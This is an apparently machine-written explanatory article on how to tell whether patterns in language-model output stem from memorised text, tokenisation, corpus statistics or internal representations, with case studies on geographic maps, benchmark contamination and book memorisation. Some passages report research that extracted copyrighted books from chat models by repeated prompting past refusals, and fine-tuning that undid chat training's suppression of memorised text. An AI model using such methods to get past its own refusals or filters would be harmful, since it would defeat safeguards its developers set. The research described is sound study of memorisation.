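# How to tell whether a pattern in a language model's output comes from memorised text, tokenisation, training-data statistics or internal representations

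## What could produce a pattern in a model's output

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text. Developers train it on a corpus, a collection of web pages, books, code and other writing that can run to trillions of words. The trained model's answers often contain patterns that nobody put there on purpose. For example, asking a model whether thousands of points on the globe are land or water and plotting its answers produces a map with rough continents. When a model is given sums with increasingly long numbers, its errors may cluster at particular numbers of digits.

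A pattern in a model's output can have at least four sources. The model may have memorised a passage that contains the answer. The tokeniser, which splits text into units, may have affected the output. The pattern may reflect how common or rare the words are in the training data. Or the model may represent a quantity such as longitude internally and compute the answer from it. The same output can fit several of these explanations, so telling them apart usually means changing something and seeing whether the pattern disappears.

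### From a string to a probability

A model receives text as tokens rather than letters. A program called a tokeniser cuts the string into these tokens, which are words, parts of words, punctuation marks or short runs of digits, each with its own entry in a fixed vocabulary. *Tokenization counts* (2024) explains that most leading models use some variant of byte pair encoding. This procedure starts with very small units, merges the two that most often occur side by side in a sample of text, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches a set size. Common words end up as one token and rare words as several.

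Tokenisers often have a separate rule for splitting numbers. The tokeniser of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 has a token for every string of one, two or three digits and splits longer numbers into groups of three from the left, so 1234567 becomes 123, 456 and 7. Alibaba's Qwen models split every number into single digits, according to the *Qwen Technical Report* (2023). Both conventions are still in use. *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen* (2026) lists one digit per token for Qwen3.8 and groups of up to three for MiniMax-M3.1-Flash. In a latitude of 34 degrees, the number 34 is therefore one token for GPT-4 and two for a Qwen model, 3 and 4.

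The model then replaces each token with a vector, a long list of numbers. What happens next is easiest to follow in the terms of Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. They call the vector at each token position the residual stream. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. It passes through a stack of layers, and each layer reads the vector, computes something from it and adds the result back in. A layer has two parts. Attention moves information from one token position to another, which is how the digits of a latitude can affect the answer at the end of the question. The feed-forward part, or MLP, works on one position at a time. Written as an equation, with *h* for the residual stream and ℓ for the number of the layer, the update is

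$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{MLP}}$$

The version of Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets, also called weights) has 28 layers, and the version with 72 billion has 80, as the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) records. After the last layer the model rescales the final vector and multiplies it by a matrix, the unembedding, which yields one score *z* for each token in the vocabulary. Qwen 2.5 has 151,643 ordinary tokens, so it computes at least that many scores. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

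$$p(i) = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

To write a text, the software picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the input and runs the model again.

A model can produce some patterns with few or no layers. Elhage and colleagues consider a transformer with all its layers removed, which can only compute scores for the next token directly from the current one. The best it can do is match how often one token follows another in the corpus, so "Barack" raises the score of "Obama", for example. Every full-sized transformer also has this direct path, alongside whatever its layers add. Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, fitted a linear map at each layer of eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 models to read off the coming prediction. At about 20 per cent of positions, the model's final top choice already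 ranked first at the first layer. By about a fifth of the way through the network, the figure was 35 per cent.

### The land-and-water map

In August 2025 a blogger who signs as henry published a post called "How Does A Blind Model See The Earth?". Willison (2025), who linked to it on 13 August, called it a "creative new micro-eval", a small informal test of a model. In the test, henry picks points at regular steps of latitude and longitude and tells the model to reply with only "Land" or "Water" for each one. Each point goes into a separate query, so the model has no access to its earlier answers and neighbouring points cannot agree merely because it copied the last reply.

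henry then takes the probabilities of the two words and rescales them to add up to one. This is the same as computing

$$P_{\text{map}}(\text{land}) = \frac{p(\text{Land})}{p(\text{Land}) + p(\text{Water})} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(z_{\text{Land}} - z_{\text{Water}})}}$$

so a pixel depends only on the difference between two scores. A model that gives "Land" 0.6 and "Water" 0.2 gets a value of 0.75. So does a model that gives them 0.06 and 0.02 and puts the remaining 0.92 on words that do not answer the question. Most of the maps have a resolution of 2 degrees, and a full globe at that step takes 180 × 90 = 16,200 queries. Anthropic's interface and some others do not give out the probabilities. There henry usually asks four times with random sampling and counts the answers, which leaves only five possible values for a pixel and adds some speckle of its own.

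The Qwen 2.5 models show the clearest progression. The map from the half-billion-parameter model is all land. The 1.5-billion model's map has land in the north-east and much less in the south-west, which roughly matches the Earth. At 7 billion parameters, rough versions of America and Oceania are separate from Eurasia, as large shapes with smooth edges. Africa and South America appear in larger models, and the largest produces a recognisable world map, though one reader noted that its Australia is huge. The 1.5-billion and 7-billion models both have 28 layers, so the improvement between them cannot come from extra depth.

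The all-land map at the bottom of the series is weaker evidence than it seems that the model lacks geographic knowledge. If a model has a strong general bias towards "Land", that bias adds the same amount to the score difference at every point, which pushes every pixel close to one and hides any underlying variation. Small models also follow instructions badly, so Decoupes and Guille, in *Determinants of Geographic Information Quality in Large Language Models* (2026), examined the models' internal vectors as well as their written answers.

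One of the Qwen maps also contains a cross along the points where latitude and longitude are the same number, such as 30° N, 30° E or 30° S, 30° W. Because the prompt gives the hemisphere as a letter, these points form two diagonals, which meet at zero latitude and zero longitude in the sea off West Africa. No coastline follows these diagonals. henry points out the cross but doesn't explain it. It might come from the same digit tokens repeating in the prompt, or from the training data, if people who make up example coordinates tend to write the same number twice.

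GPT-4.1 drew such a sharp map that henry suspects OpenAI trained it on synthetic geographic data, meaning text that a program or another model generated for training. henry doubts that training on images helped, because the text-only Llama 405B drew a similarly sharp map. That comparison also weakens the case for synthetic data, unless Meta used synthetic geographic data too. Synthetic training text is common. For example, Alibaba's team had an earlier Qwen model generate training text for Qwen 2.5 in mathematics, code and "knowledge domains", which may or may not have included geography.

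### The dispute about the smooth continents

A reader commenting on the post asked whether the maps just reflected geographic data in the training text. henry could not be sure what the corpus contained but doubted that this was the full explanation, for two reasons. First, the exact question is very unlikely to appear in the corpus. Second, populated places dominate the corpus, so recall of stored places should produce spikes of land around cities, but the smaller models' mistakes appear as broad elliptical blobs. henry concluded that the models have some internal notion of geographical distance.

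Another commenter, Leo, was not persuaded and listed public sources of coordinates that had probably been in the training text, including GeoNames (a database of named places), Natural Earth, OpenStreetMap and a high-resolution database of shorelines. On this view, the maps show which geographic patterns the models retained from text full of coordinate tables. Leo also asked how anyone could infer an internal concept of distance from elliptical blobs. A third reader expected that the models were using the coordinates in Wikipedia articles and on the CIA's website.

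henry's reply is an argument from appearance. It does count against bare lookup, in which a model answers correctly at stored points and guesses elsewhere. It is much weaker against stored places combined with some smoothing. Suppose a model has stored the positions of a thousand cities and treats any point as land to the extent that it lies near one of them. If "near" means 50 kilometres, the map has spikes. If it means 1,500 kilometres, the spikes run together into blobs of roughly continental shape. That model would have a notion of distance, as henry says, and would owe its map to recalled coordinates, as Leo says.

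In the post, henry doesn't search a training corpus or probe the models' internal vectors. henry mentions in the comments extracting maps of biomes and country borders from embedding models, which turn texts into vectors, but gives no results there. A footnote deals with tokenisation only in the answers. Where a tokeniser splits "Land" into "La" and "nd", henry looks up the probability of "La". Tokenisation of the coordinates is a larger worry, because in a Qwen model all the latitudes from 30 to 39 begin with the same token, and that alone might make the model give similar answers for neighbouring latitudes. If it did, the edges of the blobs should fall at multiples of ten more often than by chance, which anyone with the maps could check.

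Truong, Lau and Qi (2026) provided more direct evidence on recalled coordinates half a year later in *GPSBench*, a test of 14 models, including GPT-4.1. In one task they gave a model a coordinate and asked for the city. They then shifted the coordinates at random, typically by between 10 metres and 1 kilometre. If the model was relying on memorised pairs of coordinates and places, changing the digits should lower its accuracy. Accuracy hardly changed, staying between 79 and 82 per cent for the country and between 6 and 9 per cent for the city. In a second test they gave a place's name and latitude and asked for its longitude, which a model that had memorised GeoNames could recite. On average the models came within a tenth of a degree 8.3 per cent of the time, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, did so 12.4 per cent of the time.

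These numbers make it unlikely that a model memorised all of GeoNames. They don't rule out that it stored a few thousand well-known cities to the nearest degree, because a shift of 1 kilometre rarely changes a rounded coordinate. That many cities might be enough for a blurry world map, since a 2-degree pixel is about 220 kilometres wide at the equator. The benchmark also covers only cities, while most of henry's pixels are ocean.

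A reader asked in the comments what would happen with what3words, a service that names every small square on Earth with three unrelated words. With ordinary coordinates, a model can reasonably infer that a point between two land points is land. Neighbouring what3words squares have unrelated names, so the model would need to have memorised where the address is. Someone in the thread had tried one address in Westminster, London, on GPT-5 with web search switched on, and the model concluded that it was probably in the sea. The failure fits the idea that the maps depend on interpolating between numbers. But this was a single query, and what3words addresses are far rarer in text than coordinates, which could also explain the failure.

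Answers can also look right when no coherent map lies behind them. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) describes transformers that produced routes through Manhattan. The researchers reconstructed the street map that the routes implied, giving the model the benefit of the doubt wherever they could, and still got streets with physically impossible orientations. To check that a few slips in otherwise correct routes could not explain the impossible streets, they added artificial errors to true routes and compared the resulting maps.

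### The four explanations and what each predicts

The first explanation is memorised text. In verbatim memorisation, a model can reproduce a passage word for word because that passage was in its training data. For the land-and-water map, the relevant passages would be rows of coordinate tables or sentences that give a place's position.

Tokenisation explains a pattern when the pattern follows token boundaries. The possible seams at multiples of ten would be an example, as would the cross if it comes from repeated digit tokens.

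The third candidate, corpus statistics, covers patterns that depend on how often words occur, alone or together, rather than on any single passage. A model may favour "Land" because the word is more common, or "Water" after a high southern latitude because such latitudes tend to appear in text about the ocean. Truong and colleagues found that models named the right city for 14.7 per cent of North American coordinates and 2.6 per cent of South Asian ones, while the models' accuracy at computing distances varied by less than nine percentage points between regions. Unequal coverage in the training text is the natural explanation, though their benchmark includes no corpus counts.

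An internal representation, the last of the four, is a pattern in the model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing a text, including the residual stream) that tracks some property and that later layers use to produce the answer. Simple linear probes can read latitude and longitude out of the activations of several models, as the blog post *There is a globe in your LLM* illustrates. But a quantity that a probe can read may still play no part in the output, in which case it doesn't meet this definition.

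The explanations differ in what they predict when somebody interferes with the wording, the token split, the corpus or the activations.

| If the pattern comes from | New wording, same meaning | Same text, different token split | Different frequency in the corpus | Altered activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised text | It fades as the prompt departs from the stored passage | It often weakens, because the input no longer matches the stored sequence | It goes if the passage goes; other text on the subject matters little | Blocking recall damages that passage and leaves similar facts mostly intact |
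| Tokenisation | It stays if the key strings keep the same split | It moves with the token boundaries, or disappears | Little change while the tokeniser stays the same | No specific prediction |
| Corpus statistics | It shifts towards whatever is frequent with the new words | Little change | It grows or shrinks with the counts | No specific prediction |
| Internal representation | It survives, including in other notations | It survives if the layers can reassemble the pieces | It survives the loss of any one passage and weakens if the whole subject becomes rare | Changing the encoded value changes the answer to match |

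The columns are hard to keep apart in practice, because rewording a prompt nearly always changes its tokens too. henry found that the exact phrasing of the question made little difference, which is weak evidence against a stored passage. But a reader who asked GPT-4o point by point about the Mandelbrot set, a mathematical figure, got a visibly better picture from a slightly different prompt, which the reader had not kept. The corpus column is the most expensive to test, because nobody outside a large company can retrain a model on the 18 trillion tokens that went into Qwen 2.5. Researchers instead compare frequent cases with rare ones or train smaller models.

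A single pattern can have several possible explanations. When Decoupes and Guille asked models for the coordinates of French towns, some Mistral and Llama models failed to give negative longitudes. For towns in Brittany, which is west of the Greenwich meridian, the longitudes were roughly the right size but lacked the minus sign, which placed the towns east of the meridian. The models may have trouble with the minus sign as a token, or positive longitudes may be more common in text about France because most of the country lies east of Greenwich. A sample answer in the same paper, from the original Mistral 7B, puts La Rochelle on the correct side of the meridian but writes the longitude with a W instead of a minus sign. The error may therefore come from the notation or from the step that converted the answers into decimals. Asking again for "degrees west" and reading the replies by hand would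 quickly narrow down the cause.

### Explanations that hold at the same time

More than one of the four explanations can be true of the same pattern. A model trained only on text learns its representations from that text. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) derives map-like arrangements of words from how often the words occur together. A memorised passage is stored in the same weights as everything else the model has learned, and the model recalls it through activations, so finding activity that matters to an answer does not rule out memorisation.

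The mechanisms can also overlap. *Reason to Rote* (2025) trained models on reasoning problems, some with wrong answers, and the models memorised the wrong answers while still learning the general rule. It then traced the components behind each behaviour, and those used for the general rule appeared to be a subset of those used for the memorised errors. The models had memorised individual examples with wrong answers rather than passages of text, so the result may not apply to a memorised paragraph or table. A doctoral thesis, *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026), cites mathematical work in which one network stores facts and learns rules at once, and argues that generalisation develops from memory.

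It is therefore more useful to ask which change would remove the land-and-water map than whether the map "is" memorisation or representation, which is likely to produce a long argument and no answer. Truong and colleagues tested such a change on a different error. Models tended to wrongly place Toronto (43.7° N) north of Portland, Oregon (45.5° N), apparently because Canada is north of the United States. When the researchers added both cities' coordinates to the question, accuracy on questions of this type rose from 70 to 100 per cent, in a benchmark of only 22 questions. The models could evidently split and compare the numbers, so the error had come from what they associated with the city names alone. It would take a different change to find out whether those associations came from word counts that tie Canada to the north or from a coarse internal map of countries.

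## Continuation tests for memorised text

The most direct check for memorised text is to give a model the beginning of a passage and see whether it produces the real ending. A question from the land-and-water map does not work for this, because a model can guess its one-word ending. A row of a coordinate table would work better, and the longitude questions that Truong and colleagues asked came close to such a test. Most continuation tests use longer texts, such as novels, encyclopedia articles and exam questions, because a long ending is usually harder to guess.

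### The basic test

Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, describe the usual procedure, which has four steps.

1. Choose a passage that is in the training data, or that may be.
2. Convert it to tokens and split it into a prefix and a suffix, often of 50 tokens each. Fifty tokens are about 38 English words.
3. Give the model only the prefix and let it write as many tokens as the suffix has. At each step the software takes the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding, so the same prefix always gives the same output.
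4. Compare the output with the real suffix.

With exact matching, one wrong comma counts as a failure. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) also accepts endings that differ from the original in a few tokens. It measures the difference by Hamming distance, which is the number of positions where the tokens differ, and by edit distance, or Levenshtein distance, which is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. If a model skips one token near the start of a 50-token suffix and gets the rest right, every later token sits one place too early, so the Hamming distance may be close to 50, while the edit distance is only 2.

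Altering the prefix gives a further check, because verbatim recall should depend on seeing the stored words. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Frequency*, took about 10,000 passages from the training data of Pythia, a family of open models, and inserted, deleted, replaced or swapped tokens in the prefixes. They scored each output from 0 to 1 by its overlap with the real suffix. The score fell by 0.6 for passages the models had memorised and by 0.01 for the others, but most of the others had scored close to zero with the original prefix, so their scores could not fall much further.

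### More than one attempt

Greedy decoding can miss a passage that the model has stored. Hayes and colleagues give an example in which Pythia 12B got the first 36 tokens of the suffix right, then ranked the correct next token second. Greedy decoding therefore chose the wrong token, and the rest of the output diverged from the original. Sampling from the 40 most probable tokens at each step instead gave the model a 16.2 per cent chance of producing the whole suffix.

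If a suffix has probability *q* on each attempt, the chance of missing it *n* times in a row is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. The chance of getting it at least once is therefore

$$P(\text{at least once in } n \text{ samples}) = 1 - (1-q)^n$$

With *q* = 0.01 and *n* = 100, the probability of generating the suffix at least once is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. Reaching 95 per cent takes about 300 samples. Repeated sampling can make a weak result look strong. The probability is about 63 per cent whenever *q* is small and *n* equals 1/*q*, so even a suffix with a probability of one in a million will probably appear in a million attempts. A report that a model "reproduced" a passage therefore means little unless it gives the number of attempts.

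Researchers with access to the model's probabilities don't need to draw any samples for an exact match. They run the model once over the complete passage, read off the probability it gives to each real token of the suffix, and multiply:

$$q = \prod_{t} p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Here *x*ₜ is a token of the suffix and *x*₍<ₜ₎ is everything before it. Hayes and colleagues checked this shortcut on 250 Wikipedia passages by also drawing 1,000 samples for each, and the results agreed.

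Testing for near matches takes much more computation, because it requires adding up the probabilities of all acceptable variants. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, more than a trillion texts differ from a 50-token suffix in at most two places. Sampling is also slow. Cooper and colleagues estimate that measuring a probability of 0.001 reliably takes about 100,000 samples. They instead use beam search, which keeps a small number of the most probable partial continuations at each step. It takes about as much computation as 20 samples and gives a lower bound on the true probability.

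Continuation tests detect more memorised text when they count near matches as well as exact ones. For one passage of *The Great Gatsby*, Meta's Llama 1 13B had a 14.3 per cent chance of producing the exact suffix, and including two slightly different versions raised the total to at least 35.8 per cent. The share of Wikipedia passages that the researchers could extract from OLMo 2 32B rose from 1.42 to 2.57 per cent when they included near matches.

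### Long endings that are easy to predict

The length of a suffix is weak evidence of whether a model memorised it unless we also know how predictable its tokens are. Predictability is easiest to count in bits. A token with probability *p* carries −log₂ *p* bits, so a token with a probability of one quarter carries 2 bits. A 25-token suffix that averages 2 bits per token carries 50 bits in total, so its probability is 2⁻⁵⁰, or about one in a quadrillion. A suffix of the same length that averages 0.1 bits per token carries 2.5 bits, so its probability is 2⁻²·⁵, or about 18 per cent, which is about 200 trillion times higher.

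Standard licences and numbered lists can easily have that few bits per token, and so can a table of latitudes at two-degree steps, which a model can extend by following the rule. Because models sometimes continue unseen text correctly, a suffix is evidence of memorisation only if it is much more probable than it would be for a model that never trained on the passage.

In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) count a 50-token suffix as memorised if its probability is at least 0.1 per cent, which requires the model to give each token a probability of about 87 per cent on average. To test the method on text that the models could not have memorised, they used novels from 2025, published after Meta's Llama 3.1 models were trained. In one of these novels, excluding the copyright notice and popular quotations,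 no suffix came within a factor of a trillion of the threshold. The threshold is therefore very cautious for ordinary prose, but it would need new controls before being used on tables or computer code.

Another control used Phi 4, a Microsoft model whose training data did not include whole copyrighted books. In the test, Phi 4 could continue four short stretches of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. All four were famous quotations, including a passage from the King James Bible and a line from a speech by Barack Obama, which Phi 4 had probably memorised from other sources. A successful continuation can therefore show that a model has memorised the words without showing which document they came from.

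### Qwen2.5 and the MATH-500 problems

In 2025 some researchers reported that Qwen2.5 models improved at mathematics even after reinforcement learning with random rewards. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems and the training makes rewarded answers more likely. Random rewards carry no information about which answers are right, and they did little for Llama models. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) suspected that Qwen's training data had included the test questions, a problem called contamination.

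Their main test set was MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from a public collection. They gave each model the first 80, 60 or 40 per cent of a problem and checked whether it reproduced the rest under greedy decoding. Given the first 60 per cent, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest exactly for 54.6 per cent of the problems, compared with 3.8 per cent for Llama3.1-8B, a model of similar size. In one case, Qwen2.5-7B, the general-purpose version, was given only "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". It completed the question with the original condition about 2²⁴ and gave the correct answer, 7, while Llama wrote a different question.

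The table gives the percentage of endings that each model reproduced exactly, according to how much of the problem it saw.

| Test set (number of problems) | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 80% shown | 60% shown | 40% shown | Llama3.1-8B, 80% shown | 60% shown | 40% shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (500) | 65.8 | 54.6 | 39.2 | 17.8 | 3.8 | 0.6 |
| AMC (83) | 55.4 | 42.2 | 36.1 | 4.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
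| AIME 2024 (30) | 56.7 | 20.0 | 16.7 | 13.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2025 (30) | 16.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 10.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| MinervaMath (272) | 2.9 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 2.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 (100) | 5.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Llama's low scores serve as one control, showing that the MATH-500 endings are not easy for every model of this size to predict. But Llama is also weaker at mathematics, so it might be worse at anticipating what a problem will ask. A second control avoids this objection by comparing the same model's scores on problems released before and after it. LiveMathBench's May 2025 version came out after Qwen2.5, and both models scored zero on it when given the first 60 per cent of each problem.

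LiveMathBench could still differ from MATH-500 in style or difficulty. Two years of the AIME, an American school competition, make a closer comparison because the format stays the same. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed six of the 30 problems from 2024 and none from 2025, which were published after Qwen2.5 was released. The numbers are small, but if both years were equally easy to complete, a difference this large would arise by chance only about 2 per cent of the time. The 2025 problems don't seem to have been harder for the model. When given the full text, it solved five of them and four from 2024.

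The 80 per cent column shows how often models guess short endings. Given 80 per cent of the text, Qwen completed five of the 2025 AIME problems and Llama completed three. AIME problems often end with a stock request such as "Find m + n", which a model can supply without having seen the problem. Some of Qwen's 56.7 per cent on AIME 2024 must therefore be guesswork. With 60 per cent of the text, the correct guesses disappear on both new test sets, so the 60 per cent figures are much safer evidence of memorisation.

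Scores for partial overlap need the same caution. Wu and colleagues also report ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed. On LiveMathBench, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama both scored about 32 out of 100, even though neither produced an exact match when given 60 per cent of the text. On MATH-500, Qwen scored 78 and Llama 41, so Llama's score was only slightly above its score on the unseen LiveMathBench problems.

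The MinervaMath row shows that publication doesn't guarantee memorisation. The problems date from 2022, yet Qwen completed only one of the 272 when given 60 per cent of its text. Either the problems weren't in the training data or the model didn't retain them.

### Answers to half-finished questions

Wu and colleagues also checked whether the continuation contained the right final answer. Given the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B correctly answered 53.6 per cent of them and Llama3.1-8B 2.4 per cent. Llama's weakness at these problems limits what this comparison can show, because it solved only 1.6 per cent of the complete problems under the same conditions. The chat version of Llama solved 43.6 per cent of the complete problems and 15.0 per cent of the shortened ones, so a model can find some answers without the full question.

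The AIME results are more convincing. Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered four of the 2024 problems correctly whether it was given their full text or only 40 per cent of it. It answered five of the 2025 problems correctly with the full text, one with 80 per cent and none with 60 per cent. A model that has to work out the answers should get fewer right as more of the text is removed, as happened with the 2025 problems.

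Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, repeated the test with other models. Given 80 per cent of the text, Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-14B-Base answered about 60 and 58 per cent of the MATH-500 problems, but only 3.3 and 0 per cent of those from AIME 2025. They also ran the test on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, to see whether Qwen models are good at finishing questions in general. Qwen2.5-32B reproduced 23 per cent of the endings exactly, a small Llama model 20 per cent and Qwen2.5-Math-7B only 12 per cent. A general ability to finish questions is therefore unlikely to explain the MATH-500 results.

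### Random rewards on new arithmetic

Wu and colleagues then tested whether random rewards would still help on problems the model could not have memorised. They wrote a program, RandomCalculation, that generates random expressions with 1 to 20 operations, using whole numbers from 0 to 100 and fractions, squares and cubes made from them. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 expressions with five operations and, in a separate run, on 700 with ten. They kept 300 of each for testing.

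The answers are often long decimals that a model rarely gets exactly right, so the researchers gave partial credit. If *a* is the model's answer, *b* the correct one and ε a tiny number that prevents division by zero, the reward is

$$r = 1 - 0.5\min(|a-b|,\,1) - 0.5\min\left(\frac{|a-b|}{|b|+\epsilon},\,1\right)$$

If the correct value is 100, an answer of 99.5 receives a reward of about 0.75. With these correct rewards, the model improved steadily and eventually did better than the best of 16 attempts by the original model. Random rewards, which were 1 or 0 with equal probability, made training unstable and brought no reliable improvement, and rewarding wrong answers made performance collapse.

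The proposed explanation depends on a limit in the training method, which stops rewarding a change once a token's probability has moved more than 20 per cent from its old value. For a token that starts at 0.85, the upper limit is 1.02. No probability can exceed 1, so the limit never applies, and random rewards tend to make the token even more likely. A token that starts at 0.5 has limits at 0.4 and 0.6, and random rewards have little overall effect on it. Memorised answers consist mostly of high-probability tokens, so random rewards can strengthen them.

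Wu and colleagues conclude that the result rules out strong mathematical ability as the reason random rewards help Qwen. The experiment doesn't establish this, because MATH-500 and RandomCalculation differ in subject, answer format and reward, as well as in whether Qwen could have seen them. The explanation would also apply to any answer a model is confident about, memorised or not. Part of the original improvement had a simpler cause. Before any reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 50.6 per cent of MATH-500 with the standard chat formatting and 72.2 per cent without it, so training could raise the score just by getting the model used to the format. New competition problems of the same difficulty as MATH-500 would be a better comparison. For now, the exact continuations are much stronger evidence of memorisation than the training results.

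### Whole books

Experiments with books show how much of a single text a model can memorise. Cooper and colleagues tested 200 books on 14 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. They took a 100-token passage starting at every tenth character of each book and calculated the probability that a model would produce the last 50 tokens given the first 50. *The Great Gatsby* yields about 27,000 such passages.

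Most models had memorised very little of most books. Llama 3.1 70B was the main exception. Passages for which it had more than a 0.1 per cent chance of producing the right suffix covered about 96 per cent of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. With the threshold raised to 50 per cent, they still covered 43 per cent. Coverage of Richard Kadrey's novel *Sandman Slim* was below 0.4 per cent.

Averages hide these differences. The same model had memorised only about 0.6 per cent of randomly chosen passages from Books3, a large collection of pirated books in Llama's training data. A model with a low average for a corpus may therefore still have memorised a particular text, such as a popular table of coordinates.

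The researchers then tried to recover the whole of *Harry Potter* from Llama 3.1 70B. They gave it the opening characters "Mr. and Mrs. D" and used beam search to generate 50 tokens at a time, feeding the output back in. Beyond that, they only inserted the next chapter heading when the model would otherwise have stopped. The result scored 0.992 for similarity with the original, where 1 is a perfect match. Most of the differences were in spacing, capital letters and other formatting.

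Commercial chat models are harder to test, because they tend to reply to a text instead of continuing it and often refuse to reproduce books. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, gave four such models the opening of a book and repeatedly asked for more. They counted only blocks of at least 100 words that matched the original almost exactly. They recovered 95.8 per cent of the first *Harry Potter* book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8 per cent from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3 per cent from Grok 3 and 4.0 per cent from GPT-4.1. They recovered 10 per cent or less of most other books. As a control, they tried a novel published in July 2025, after all four models were trained, and none of the models could continue it.

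Each percentage comes from a single run with settings the researchers chose for that model, so the figures can't be used to rank the models by how much they have memorised. They show that commercial models can store very long texts, and that the amount stored varies greatly from book to book.

### Stored text that does not come out

A failed continuation is much weaker evidence than a successful one. GPT-4.1's result was 4.0 per cent, for example, because the model refused to continue after the first chapter. Ahmed and colleagues point out that it may have memorised later chapters too.

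Chat training can hide memorised text without removing it. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) measured the share of a book's words that versions of Llama 3.1 405B reproduced in runs of at least five words, over many attempts. The base model, which had no chat training, reproduced up to 92 per cent. The chat version reproduced between 10.5 and 24.5 per cent. After the researchers trained the chat version further on novels by Haruki Murakami, it reproduced between 49.7 and 80.3 per cent of books by other authors.

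Some runs of five words will match by chance, so counting them can overstate memorisation. But the base model also produced a run of 2,680 words, which chance can't explain. The Murakami novels don't contain the text of the other books, so the model must have kept it through the chat training. In a related experiment on *The Handmaid's Tale* with three other models, further training on Virginia Woolf's novels also brought back long passages, while training on machine-written stories brought back almost none.

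The Qwen models show a similar pattern. When given the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 problem, the base version of Qwen3-14B reproduced 43.6 per cent of the endings and the chat version 7.4 per cent. Testing only the chat version would have missed most of the evidence for contamination, so the base model is the better one to test when it is available.

Output filters can also make a successful continuation look like a failure. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes returned an empty reply with the book's title and a notice that it had stopped because of recitation. A test that scores only the reply's text would count this as a failure, but the notice suggests that the model had started to reproduce the book, which triggered the filter.

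A continuation test can miss memorised text if the prefix is too short. Cooper and colleagues could extract about 12.5 per cent of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* from Llama 3.1 70B with 50 tokens of context, and nearly 80 per cent with 800. Even with longer prefixes, they extracted nothing but the copyright notice from the 2025 novel that they used as a control, so the extra context was bringing out stored text and not just making the endings easier to guess.

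Continuation tests also miss knowledge that a model has kept without the original wording. When Ahmed and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 to continue *A Game of Thrones*, it wrote scenes with the right characters and much of the plot, but no verbatim block long enough to count as a match. Tu and colleagues also warn that their test misses overlap in meaning.

Rewording a question tests whether a model's answer depends on the exact wording. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) reworded 100 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and the average accuracy of six models fell from 61.5 to 56.4 per cent. Most of the models' correct answers therefore didn't depend on the exact wording. They also hid parts of questions and answers and asked the models to restore them. DeepSeek-R1 often recovered at least half of a hidden answer option but never all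 of it, which they interpret as a distributed form of memory. A scoring problem seems at least as likely, because R1 also restored none of the hidden words in 513 questions, while the other models restored half or more, and it answered only 29 per cent of the original four-option questions correctly, barely better than guessing.

For the land-and-water map, the test's biggest weakness is probably that it can't detect knowledge learned from paraphrases. A model could learn where Nairobi is from thousands of differently worded sentences without being able to continue any of them word for word.

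## Retraining without the text to check for memorisation

The most direct way to tell whether a model has memorised a particular text is to train another model without that text and see whether it still produces the ending. Controls such as novels published after training can't settle this, because they show only how often a model guesses the endings of texts it has never seen, and the ending of the text in question may be easier to guess.

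### Endings a model can work out

In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025), Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues collected many easily predicted text endings from FineWeb-Edu, a corpus of educational web pages. Some are counting sequences, such as the ten times table or an index that runs from A to Z. Others follow a template. One website prints the title of a slide presentation and repeats it as the first line of the transcript, so a model that has learned the layout only has to copy the title. A genealogy site uses the same sentences for every surname.

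Near-duplicates have the same effect. The Sixth Amendment to the US Constitution appears on many pages with small differences, such as a missing comma, and a model can learn the standard wording from any of them. A model can also use general knowledge to predict, for example, that a list opening with the terms of office of George Washington and John Adams continues with Thomas Jefferson's. In all these cases, a model could pass a continuation test on a page it had never trained on.

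### Counterfactual memorisation

Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, turned the comparison into a measure. The counterfactual memorisation of a text is the average score on it of models trained with the text, minus the average score of models trained without it:

$$\text{mem}(x) = \underset{\text{trained with } x}{\text{mean}}\,[M(f,x)] \;-\; \underset{\text{trained without } x}{\text{mean}}\,[M(f,x)]$$

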